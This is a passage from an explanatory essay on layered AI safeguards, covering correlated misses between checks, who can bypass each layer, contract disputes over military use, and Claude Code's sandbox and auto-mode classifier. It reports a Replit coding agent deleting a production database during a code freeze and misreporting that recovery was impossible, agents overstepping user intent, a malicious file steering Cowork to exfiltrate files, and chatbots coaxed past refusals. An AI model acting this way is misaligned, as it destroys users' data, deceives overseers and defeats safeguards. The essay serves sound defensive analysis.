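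With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the job was a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on a different job.

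Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they account for about 84 per cent of the original gap.

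That analysis shows a correlation. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The experiments on remedies are more direct, and they happen to include all four combinations required for the averaging procedure. On the sepsis job, making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 points over the ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety specification raised it by 15.2 points, and doing both raised it by 31.8. Averaging each remedy's gain with and without the other gives 21.5 points for the lead, (26.4 + 16.6)/2, and 10.3 for the specification, (15.2 + 5.4)/2. Neither having agents review each other's code nor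 telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety closed the gap.

Because all of these agents were Claude models sharing a single job, the findings apply most directly to an operator who divides a task among several agents, and less directly to layers that do different jobs, such as a model and a permission check. If one agent retrieves patients' records, another summarises them and a third exports the file, each may assume that another has checked whether the requester is authorised. The operator should make one agent responsible for that check and measure violations for the whole team.

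### When layers miss the same cases

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of violations, the share that gets past both depends on how much their misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the share is 1 per cent, because the second layer catches nine in ten of the violations that get past the first. It rises to 10 per cent if both layers miss exactly the same cases, since the second layer then catches nothing that the first missed.

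For the cases in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share that both layers miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each layer misses 10 per cent of violations, both miss 1 + 9ρ per cent, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent get through, so the second layer nearly halves the violations that the first one misses. It would cut them by nine-tenths if the misses were independent. If the layers tend to catch each other's misses, the correlation is negative and less than 1 per cent get through.

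The assumption that failures are independent matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Independence is hard to achieve even when designers aim for it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI safeguards can have even more in common, and *SAGE* (2026) lists shared training data, base models, policy categories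 and infrastructure as reasons they fail together. If 2 per cent of violations get past every layer for a shared reason, adding more layers with the same weakness can't bring the total below 2 per cent.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap between AgentTrust's pattern-matching rules and a *judge*, a language model that reads an agent's proposed action and gives a verdict. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked.

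| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Pairing a judge with the rules works better than pairing it with a second judge, even though the second judge is as accurate as the first and slightly more accurate than the rules. Judges from different companies also had overlapping misses, so buying a second model from another supplier did not solve the problem. Yang also added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

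These figures come from actions that nobody had designed to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the system will look for actions that every layer misses. The rules also missed 53 per cent of the forbidden actions in an unfamiliar set about cloud services and similar systems. On another team's collection of risky code, the overlap between rules and judges was greater. Yang therefore reports finding no correlation between rules and judges in the main test, but does not claim to have shown that they are independent.

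False refusals, by contrast, can increase as layers are added, because any one layer can refuse a legitimate request. If two layers each refuse 5 per cent of such requests, together they refuse nearly 10 per cent if their errors are independent, and 5 per cent if their errors overlap completely. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their stack of seven safeguards would wrongly refuse 60 per cent of harmless test requests, but it refused 83 per cent when they ran the whole stack.

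Average contributions can change very little even when two layers miss many more of the same cases. In the invented example, training and the permission check together let through 1 per cent. If every case that got past the check also got past training, they would let through 5 per cent, or five times as many violations. Training's average contribution would fall only from 32 to 30 points, and the check's from 47 to 45.

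Breaking the results down by antiprogram can show why two layers overlap. Suppose nine in ten attempts come from curious employees and one in ten from instructions hidden in documents, and two layers each stop all the employees and none of the hidden instructions. Each layer misses 10 per cent of attempts, and the two together miss the same 10 per cent. Adding a third layer that only detects unauthorised staff would not lower that figure, but an allowlist of export destinations would help.

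## Who can change or bypass each layer

A measurement of what each layer contributes describes the system only as it was when tested. Afterwards, the operator may rewrite the prompt, a user may switch to another product that runs the same model, or someone may copy the weights onto their own computers. Even a layer that stops nearly all violations by ordinary users may not stop any by someone who can turn it off.

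### What each person can reach

The table shows what different people can usually do to each layer and what access they need. It covers what they are able to do, which may be more than they are allowed to do.

| | Model weights | System prompt | Classifiers and account controls | Tool permissions and isolation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User** (has an account) | Cannot read or edit; may get past a refusal by persisting | Can read it if published; cannot edit; may talk the model out of following it | Cannot edit; may avoid them by using a product without them | Cannot edit; gets whatever the account allows | Can switch off approval of own actions if the product offers that; cannot change the firm's review |
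| **Operator** (has administrator's rights over the product) | Cannot read; chooses the model and may fine-tune it if the developer allows | Reads, edits and removes it | Controls its own; can only apply for looser settings on the developer's | Edits and removes them | Appoints, instructs and removes reviewers |
| **Cloud host** (runs the servers) | Staff with deep access to the servers might copy them | Might read or edit it with the same access | May run a different version from the developer's | Controls the network and machines under the sandbox | May review traffic that the developer's staff never see |
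| **Developer's employee** (has access to internal systems) | Can retrain them, usually with colleagues' approval | Can edit it in the developer's own products | Can edit them or switch them off | Can edit those in the developer's own products | Can change the criteria or overrule a reviewer, if senior enough |
| **Holder of open or copied weights** (has computers that can run the model) | Reads, copies and retrains them | Writes a new one | Leaves the developer's behind; may add others | Sets them | Leaves the developer's behind; may add others |
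| **Government customer** (has a contract, and legal powers) | Cannot edit; may negotiate a custom version | Usually writes it, as an operator does | Depends on the contract | Sets them on its own networks | Uses its own staff, perhaps with the developer's |

Users can edit almost nothing, but an ordinary account is the easiest access in the table to get, and far more people have one. The table has no row for intruders because they get the access of whoever's credentials they steal.

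The trial firm should check how many layers each person can change. One administrator might control the system prompt, the permission check and the list of actions that need a reviewer. One stolen password would then let an attacker remove all three layers, even if tests showed that they miss different requests. The firm could have different people control the prompt and the permission check, and require a second person to approve changes to either. This would slow legitimate changes, including urgent repairs.

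Developers' employees have unusually broad access, and some need it for their work. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether models could plan and run a political influence campaign by themselves. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic also ran the test without its safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anyone who can run a model that way for a test can also do so for another purpose, so the developer has to log and limit that access. Written procedures are not enough, since someone at xAI bypassed the review process to edit Grok's prompt.

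### Open and copied weights

A developer's classifiers, account controls and reviewers work only on requests that pass through a service the developer runs or supervises. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computers, the conversations don't reach the developer's classifiers or reviewers, and the developer has no account to suspend. The person running the model also decides what system prompt to use, if any.

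Releasing a model's weights removes every safety layer that the developer ran around them. Only the norms trained into the weights remain, and anyone with a copy can retrain it for a small fraction of the original training cost. The developer also can't repair those copies later. Even if it finds a dangerous gap and updates its classifier immediately, the update protects only people who use its service.

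The holder of released weights can build new layers, however. A hospital could run an open model behind its own permission check on machines with no internet connection, so patients' records would never leave the building. That might protect the records better than a hosted service would. Releasing weights most weakens norms that the holder doesn't share, such as a ban on helping with weapons. A licence can still forbid such uses, but the developer may never learn of a violation.

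A thief who copies unreleased weights gains the same freedom, but has to get through the developer's security first. An intruder who reaches only the business systems can still weaken a safeguard. The intruder could take over the account of a customer whom the developer had vetted for looser filters, and use those filters without being vetted.

### How much traffic a filter sees

Even when the developer keeps the weights, some requests may never reach one of the developer's safety layers. Suppose training fails to stop 20 per cent of forbidden requests, and a filter misses 5 per cent of those it checks. If the filter checks all the traffic, 1 per cent of forbidden requests get through. If it checks only 80 per cent of the traffic, 4.8 per cent get through. Of 1,000 forbidden requests, training fails to stop 200. The filter checks 160 of these and misses 8, and the other 40 never reach it,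 so 48 get through.

In general, write t for the share that gets past training, f for the share of those that the filter misses when it sees them, and k for the share that it sees. The share of forbidden requests that get through is

t × [(1 − k) + kf]

| Filter's miss rate (f) | Share it sees (k) | Forbidden requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 90% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 80% | 4.8% |
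| 0% | 80% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 0% | 20.0% |

With 80 per cent coverage, a perfect filter would still let through 4 per cent. The developer would gain more by extending the imperfect filter to another tenth of the traffic than by perfecting it. The last row describes someone who runs a copy of the weights without retraining them.

The calculation assumes that forbidden requests are spread evenly across traffic, but people who want to avoid the filter will look for a product without it. If half the forbidden requests came through products without the filter, 10.5 per cent of them would get through, even though the filter would still cover 80 per cent of all traffic. A developer that reports coverage should therefore give it for known misuse as well as for all requests.

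Gaps arise partly because companies sell one model in several ways. Many people use Claude through Anthropic's website and apps. Some operators have their software send requests directly to the model through a developer interface, or API, and others rent the model from a cloud company. In an early account of its election work, Anthropic listed different measures for these routes: changing the prompt on its own website, auditing how customers used its API, and working with Amazon and Google to detect misuse on their platforms.

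### Wrong answers about voting

This difference between routes was central to a dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions that Google's autocomplete suggests to people looking up candidates and voting rules. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

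NPR, the American public radio network, asked the companies about these results, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesman, said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had done part of the work through an API. The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable.

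In April, Anthropic described where several of its election safeguards are. It trains Claude to treat political views even-handedly, and that training stays with the weights wherever they are deployed. It repeats this instruction in the Claude.ai system prompt, which API customers don't get. Its classifiers look for violations of its usage policy, such as deceptive campaigns, and are unlikely to flag an honest mistake about a date. On Claude.ai, questions about voter registration or polling places also trigger a banner directing American voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of current information. Claude can also search the web when that feature is on.

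In one error, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. An instruction to be politically neutral would not have corrected them, but a web search might have, and the banner would have offered the voter another source. Aciman's point is therefore plausible, but it matters which safeguards were missing. If the web answers were just as inaccurate, the additional instructions on Claude.ai did little to improve accuracy.

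The testers' comparison may still have missed some of the protection on the website. If two answers give the same wrong deadline but only one appears beside a link to TurboVote, a comparison of the text alone would score them equally. Someone could check for this by sending the same questions by both routes on the same day, with web search on and off, and recording whether the banner appeared.

NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, all but Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to two fictional voters, one liberal and one conservative. The reporters needed only an ordinary account and a few minutes to get past these refusals. Anthropic said that Claude had framed its two lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to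 handle such requests better. That edit can reach everyone on Claude.ai at once, but it doesn't affect other companies' products built on Claude.

The same boundary limits Anthropic's figures on how often these problems arise, which don't cover the API. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai, and requests that broke the election rules about 0.002 per cent. The figures also come from six weeks before the vote, when about 0.51 per cent of US conversations concerned elections. On Election Day the share was above 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to want help choosing in obscure contests, such as judicial races.

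### Contracts and usage policies

Usage policies and contracts state norms but are not layers, although companies often point to them in response to worries about misuse. Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude to spread misleading information about voting, and its classifiers and investigators look for people who do. Without the classifiers and investigators, the policy would work only on customers who read it and chose to comply.

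A contract can penalize violations, which deters customers who expect the developer to find out. It can also specify who controls each layer. A clause that lets the developer run its own filter on a customer's traffic may enforce a norm better than a clause that only states it, because the filter can stop a request before any harm occurs. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

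### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Department of War's classified networks but excluded two uses: mass surveillance inside the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the chief executive's reasons. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary one day, but said that current AI was too unreliable to control them.

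The department wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use". According to Fortune (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to agree or risk losing the contract. Amodei refused on Thursday. He said officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

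No ordinary operator can threaten to use such a law. The dispute also illustrates Akrich and Latour's point, in their glossary, that what counts as an antiprogram depends on whose program the analyst starts from. Anthropic saw the two excluded uses as the danger, while the department saw Anthropic's restrictions as an obstacle to lawful military work.

Amodei's statements do not specify which layer enforced the exceptions. "Safeguards" could mean contract terms, trained refusals, or both. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) he said that private companies should have no part in operational decisions. A supplier that stays out of those decisions will struggle to notice when a customer violates the exceptions, unless software detects it. The exceptions may therefore have relied heavily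 on the department's willingness to honour them.

### OpenAI's case for keeping the layers

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use "for all lawful purposes" but names three uses OpenAI will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argued that it could enforce these limits better than earlier agreements had, including Anthropic's, because it would control the technology around the model.

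OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, so the Defense Department doesn't receive the weights and can't install them on a drone. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and says it will not supply versions without safety training. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. OpenAI said that other laboratories, by contrast, had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department wanted technical safeguards too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

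These arrangements matter, as OpenAI says, because they keep the government customer out of the table's row for people who hold the weights. But a classifier enforces whatever norm its developer writes, and a contract that permits all lawful uses gives the customer grounds to object when the classifier blocks one. OpenAI says that it retains "full discretion" over its safeguards. The contract language it published does not include that promise or specify which side prevails if OpenAI's discretion conflicts with the customer's right to all lawful uses.

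The contract's wording on weapons is also open to dispute. It rules out independent control of autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law", which a lawyer for the department could read as the law at the time of use.

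OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only agreement doesn't allow. That holds for a weapon that has to work without a connection. The argument is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable data link, because a model in a distant data centre could in principle choose the target and send the instruction. The norm would then depend on the classifiers and staff rather than on where the weights are.

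Surveillance is harder to detect from inside the system. A request to match travel records with browsing histories may read the same whether the people in the files are foreign agents or American citizens, and a classifier may lack information about how the government obtained the records. Amodei objected that buying such records is legal, so a limit to lawful uses would not exclude them. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional language that covers commercially acquired personal information. This answers much of the objection, but because the new terms forbid "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, they could leave room for dispute about Americans whose data the system collects while looking for someone else.

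The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This is probably the easiest of the limits to enforce, because OpenAI can apply it by deciding who gets an account, without interpreting requests.

In its post, OpenAI describes the cleared staff as "in the loop" but doesn't say how much of the traffic they see or whether they can stop a request. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department breaks the terms. To do that, it would have to discover the breach and be willing to withdraw a system that soldiers may be relying on.

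### The supply chain ruling

The government carried out its threat to label Anthropic, and the company received the formal letter on 4 March. Amodei responded that the law behind the label was narrow, that the label affected only work done directly under the department's contracts, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the department had moved to another provider. Withdrawing Claude immediately would have been the company's strongest means of enforcement, but Amodei gave it up to avoid depriving troops of tools during major combat operations.

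On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding its supply chain risk designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department could still choose another supplier, but could not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by barring military contractors from unrelated business with the company.

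On 25 September, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic. The court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering what to do next (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The ruling's central point, as Eastman summarises it on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*).

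The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, criticized the ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. That uncertainty could extend to technical safeguards. A classifier that only the developer can edit might also interfere with an operation, for instance by wrongly blocking an urgent request. A developer's decision to end a contract might interfere too. If courts apply the reasoning in Eastman's summary to such cases, a company that keeps control of the layers around its model may be labeled a supply chain risk when it uses that control.

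## Moving a norm from one layer to another

When tests show that a norm depends on a weak layer, the people responsible can strengthen that layer or move the norm to another one. Moving the norm changes who controls it, and can also change what information enforcement relies on and what happens when enforcement fails.

### Choosing a layer

A layer can enforce a norm only if it receives the facts the norm depends on. A permission check can look up the trial firm's staff list, which isn't in the model's weights. Sometimes only one part of a system has the necessary fact. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, but those servers can't distinguish its requests from any other customer's, so Anthropic checks the requests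 inside the virtual machine.

Being able to correct a norm quickly matters most when nobody is sure yet what it should be. An operator can edit a system prompt in an afternoon, but Anthropic needed several weeks to revise and retrain Fable 5's biology classifier.

Moving a norm may change who can undo it. If a developer trains the model to follow a rule that used to be in the operator's prompt, the operator can no longer remove the rule by deleting a sentence. This is an improvement if the operator was likely to neglect the rule, but a nuisance if the operator understood it better than the developer does.

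Designers also have to decide whether the system should block requests or let them through when a layer fails. The better choice depends on which mistake people can repair. Blocking a data export may only delay it by an hour, whereas a leak can't be undone. But a physician who needs the data to treat a patient may not be able to wait that long.

Finally, some layers are easier for outsiders to inspect. Anthropic has published the code of the sandbox in Claude Code, so anyone can examine it. Outsiders can check a norm in the weights only by testing the model's behaviour. But isolation can hide activity from people who need to see it. Customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy is to export event logs afterwards, which does not provide live monitoring.

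### From an instruction to the environment

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business site SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his production database, which held the live data.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. But the development and live versions of the app shared one database, and the agent had direct access to it. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reported that it then told Lemkin he could not restore the data, although he was able to do so himself.

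Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". SFist (2025) quotes his announcement that Replit was separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". The company also improved its system for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, and the published app uses a separate one. For most apps, the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. With that arrangement, the agent cannot delete live rows, whatever the model proposes and however long ago the user mentioned a freeze. This is a stronger reason to expect the norm to hold than an instruction written in capital letters.

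But the separation covers less than Lemkin's instruction did. A freeze forbids changes to code as well as data, and separate databases don't stop an agent from editing code that the user later publishes. An agent with a read-only copy can't delete data, but it can still read customers' details and disclose them. Users can also misjudge which database they are working with. Replit's documentation warns that a workspace setting that reads "production" describes Replit's own platform and doesn't mean that the workspace uses the production database.

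### From approval to a sandbox and a classifier

Claude Code originally read files freely but asked the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. But users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presented, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to judge.

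Anthropic first moved part of the norm to a sandbox, where the agent can write only to the project folder and has no network access by default. The agent can work within those limits without asking permission. This cut approval requests by 84 per cent.

The sandbox restricts the commands that the agent runs, but the built-in file tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's documentation. Data can also leave by any network route that the user permits. Cowork had this problem too, despite the stronger boundary of a virtual machine. Someone outside Anthropic showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could cause the agent to send other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The destination was on the allowlist because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic then added a check inside the virtual machine to accept only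 requests that carry the session's own credential.

The next step was *auto mode*, in which a classifier replaces the user's approval. It has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages for most other actions. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action look reasonable, or the output of tools, which might contain hidden instructions.

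The two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. They missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

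Anthropic then compared the classifier with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. The averaging procedure used for other pairs of layers attributes about 82 percentage points to the classifier and about 7 to the testers. Keeping human approval alongside the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, assuming people had behaved the same way with the classifier in place. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

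Anthropic's testers did much worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests even with the least informative screen. But the volunteers only reviewed requests, half of which were unsafe. The testers were busy with another task and saw one dangerous request each, which is closer to ordinary use. They were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk.

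Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work. The figures omit unflagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm for all sessions.

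A test by the company Trajectory Labs shows how much the value of such a layer depends on the model. The testers made 720 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without it was only 0.09 per cent, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's automatic reviewer lowered the rate from 19.03 per cent with full access to 5.83 per cent. The reviewer prevented over a hundred times as many attacks as auto mode, although it let more through.

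Relying on the user's messages gave the classifier a new weakness. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that defences based on the user's intentions cannot help when the user has typed the instruction, and that limits on file and network access have to stop the leak.

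Claude Code falls back to manual approval by the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By then the user may have had little recent practice at reviewing commands, and the requests will come from a session that has already gone wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### From refusal to vetted access

Training a model to refuse hacking requests blocks security professionals as well as criminals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

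Both companies now relax some restrictions for people they have checked. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused by default to demonstrate a published software flaw but built the demonstration for a vetted user. It refused to try the demonstration on a live system for that user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model available only with stronger verification, did so.

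In August 2026, OpenAI measured how often its next models completed requests for advanced security work. The figures, from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), separate two layers:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters around the model removed for vetted users | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved advanced work | 95.0% |

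Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model still refused, so OpenAI had to train a different version to move this norm out of the weights. The filters might still block many of these requests if the model were willing to answer them, and running GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the standard filters would show how many. The test used especially sensitive requests, so removing the filters may help vetted users much more in routine defensive work.

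For people given access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, the norm against criminal hacking now depends mainly on identity checks, account security, monitoring and signed promises about use. These controls may still not establish the decisive fact, which is whether the owner of the target system has agreed to the test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires in-house teams that attack their own organisation's systems to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Teams give this confirmation when they apply, so it doesn't show whether a particular request months later concerns a system that anyone agreed to have tested.

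Anthropic limits the damage by dividing access into tiers. The lowest tier is open to individuals for defensive work. The middle tier is for organisations whose teams simulate attacks, with up to 75 users each. The highest is for organisations testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users each, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. If an organisation in the upper two tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

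Monitoring depends on seeing what customers do. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data. OpenAI may restrict its permissive models on outside platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to steal. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An unauthorised group gained access anyway, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had not used the model for attacks but still had access. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened account security. OpenAI requires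 individuals to use hardware security keys, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived software credentials, even in its lowest tier, from 15 December 2026.

Honest people without the right paperwork can be excluded. A small testing firm that lacks recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's middle tier only if, among other evidence, it can show at least a year of registration and two certified testers, and a capable new firm may have neither.

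### From the prompt to the weights

Developers often try a rule in the system prompt before training it into a model. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares these prompts to warning signs, which were probably put up because somebody once did something foolish. On this view, a line in the prompt should become unnecessary once training has removed the behaviour it warns against.

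Developers sometimes remove instructions from a system prompt when they release a new model. The published prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included instructions to avoid describing actions between asterisks unless a user wanted that style, and to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed both instructions from the prompt for Opus 4.7. Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that this was "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way".

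That is an inference from the text of two prompts, not a measurement. The explanation for another deletion is better supported. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated who the American president was because the model's training data ended too early to be reliable about it. Opus 4.7 had more recent training data, so it no longer needed the line. But that line supplied a fact, which a model can learn from newer text without being trained to follow a norm.

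The ban on "genuinely" and similar words later returned. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found it in the September prompt for Fable 5.1, which belongs to a different family of Claude models from Opus. Training may have fixed the habit in Opus but not in Fable, or Anthropic may have dropped the ban from the Opus prompt for another reason, such as brevity.

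A line missing from a published prompt may have moved to an unpublished part of it. Fable 5's published prompt specified when the model could end an abusive conversation, but Fable 5.1's did not. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, it described detailed rules and attributed them to additional instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. A model's account of its own instructions is not conclusive, but this one suggests how an outsider could mistake the effect of an unpublished instruction for the effect of training.

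A tester could distinguish these explanations by running the old and new models without a system prompt and counting the unwanted words. If only the old model used them often, the change would be in the weights.

If a norm moves into the weights, it also applies in operators' products that don't use Claude.ai's prompt. But outsiders can no longer read a dated sentence stating the norm or delete it to test its effect, and Anthropic can no longer correct the norm quickly. Fable 5.1's prompt shows why a developer might want that speed. Within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, the prompt gained a long section forbidding the model to reproduce song lyrics. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

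### Comparing guardrails, exact checks and approval

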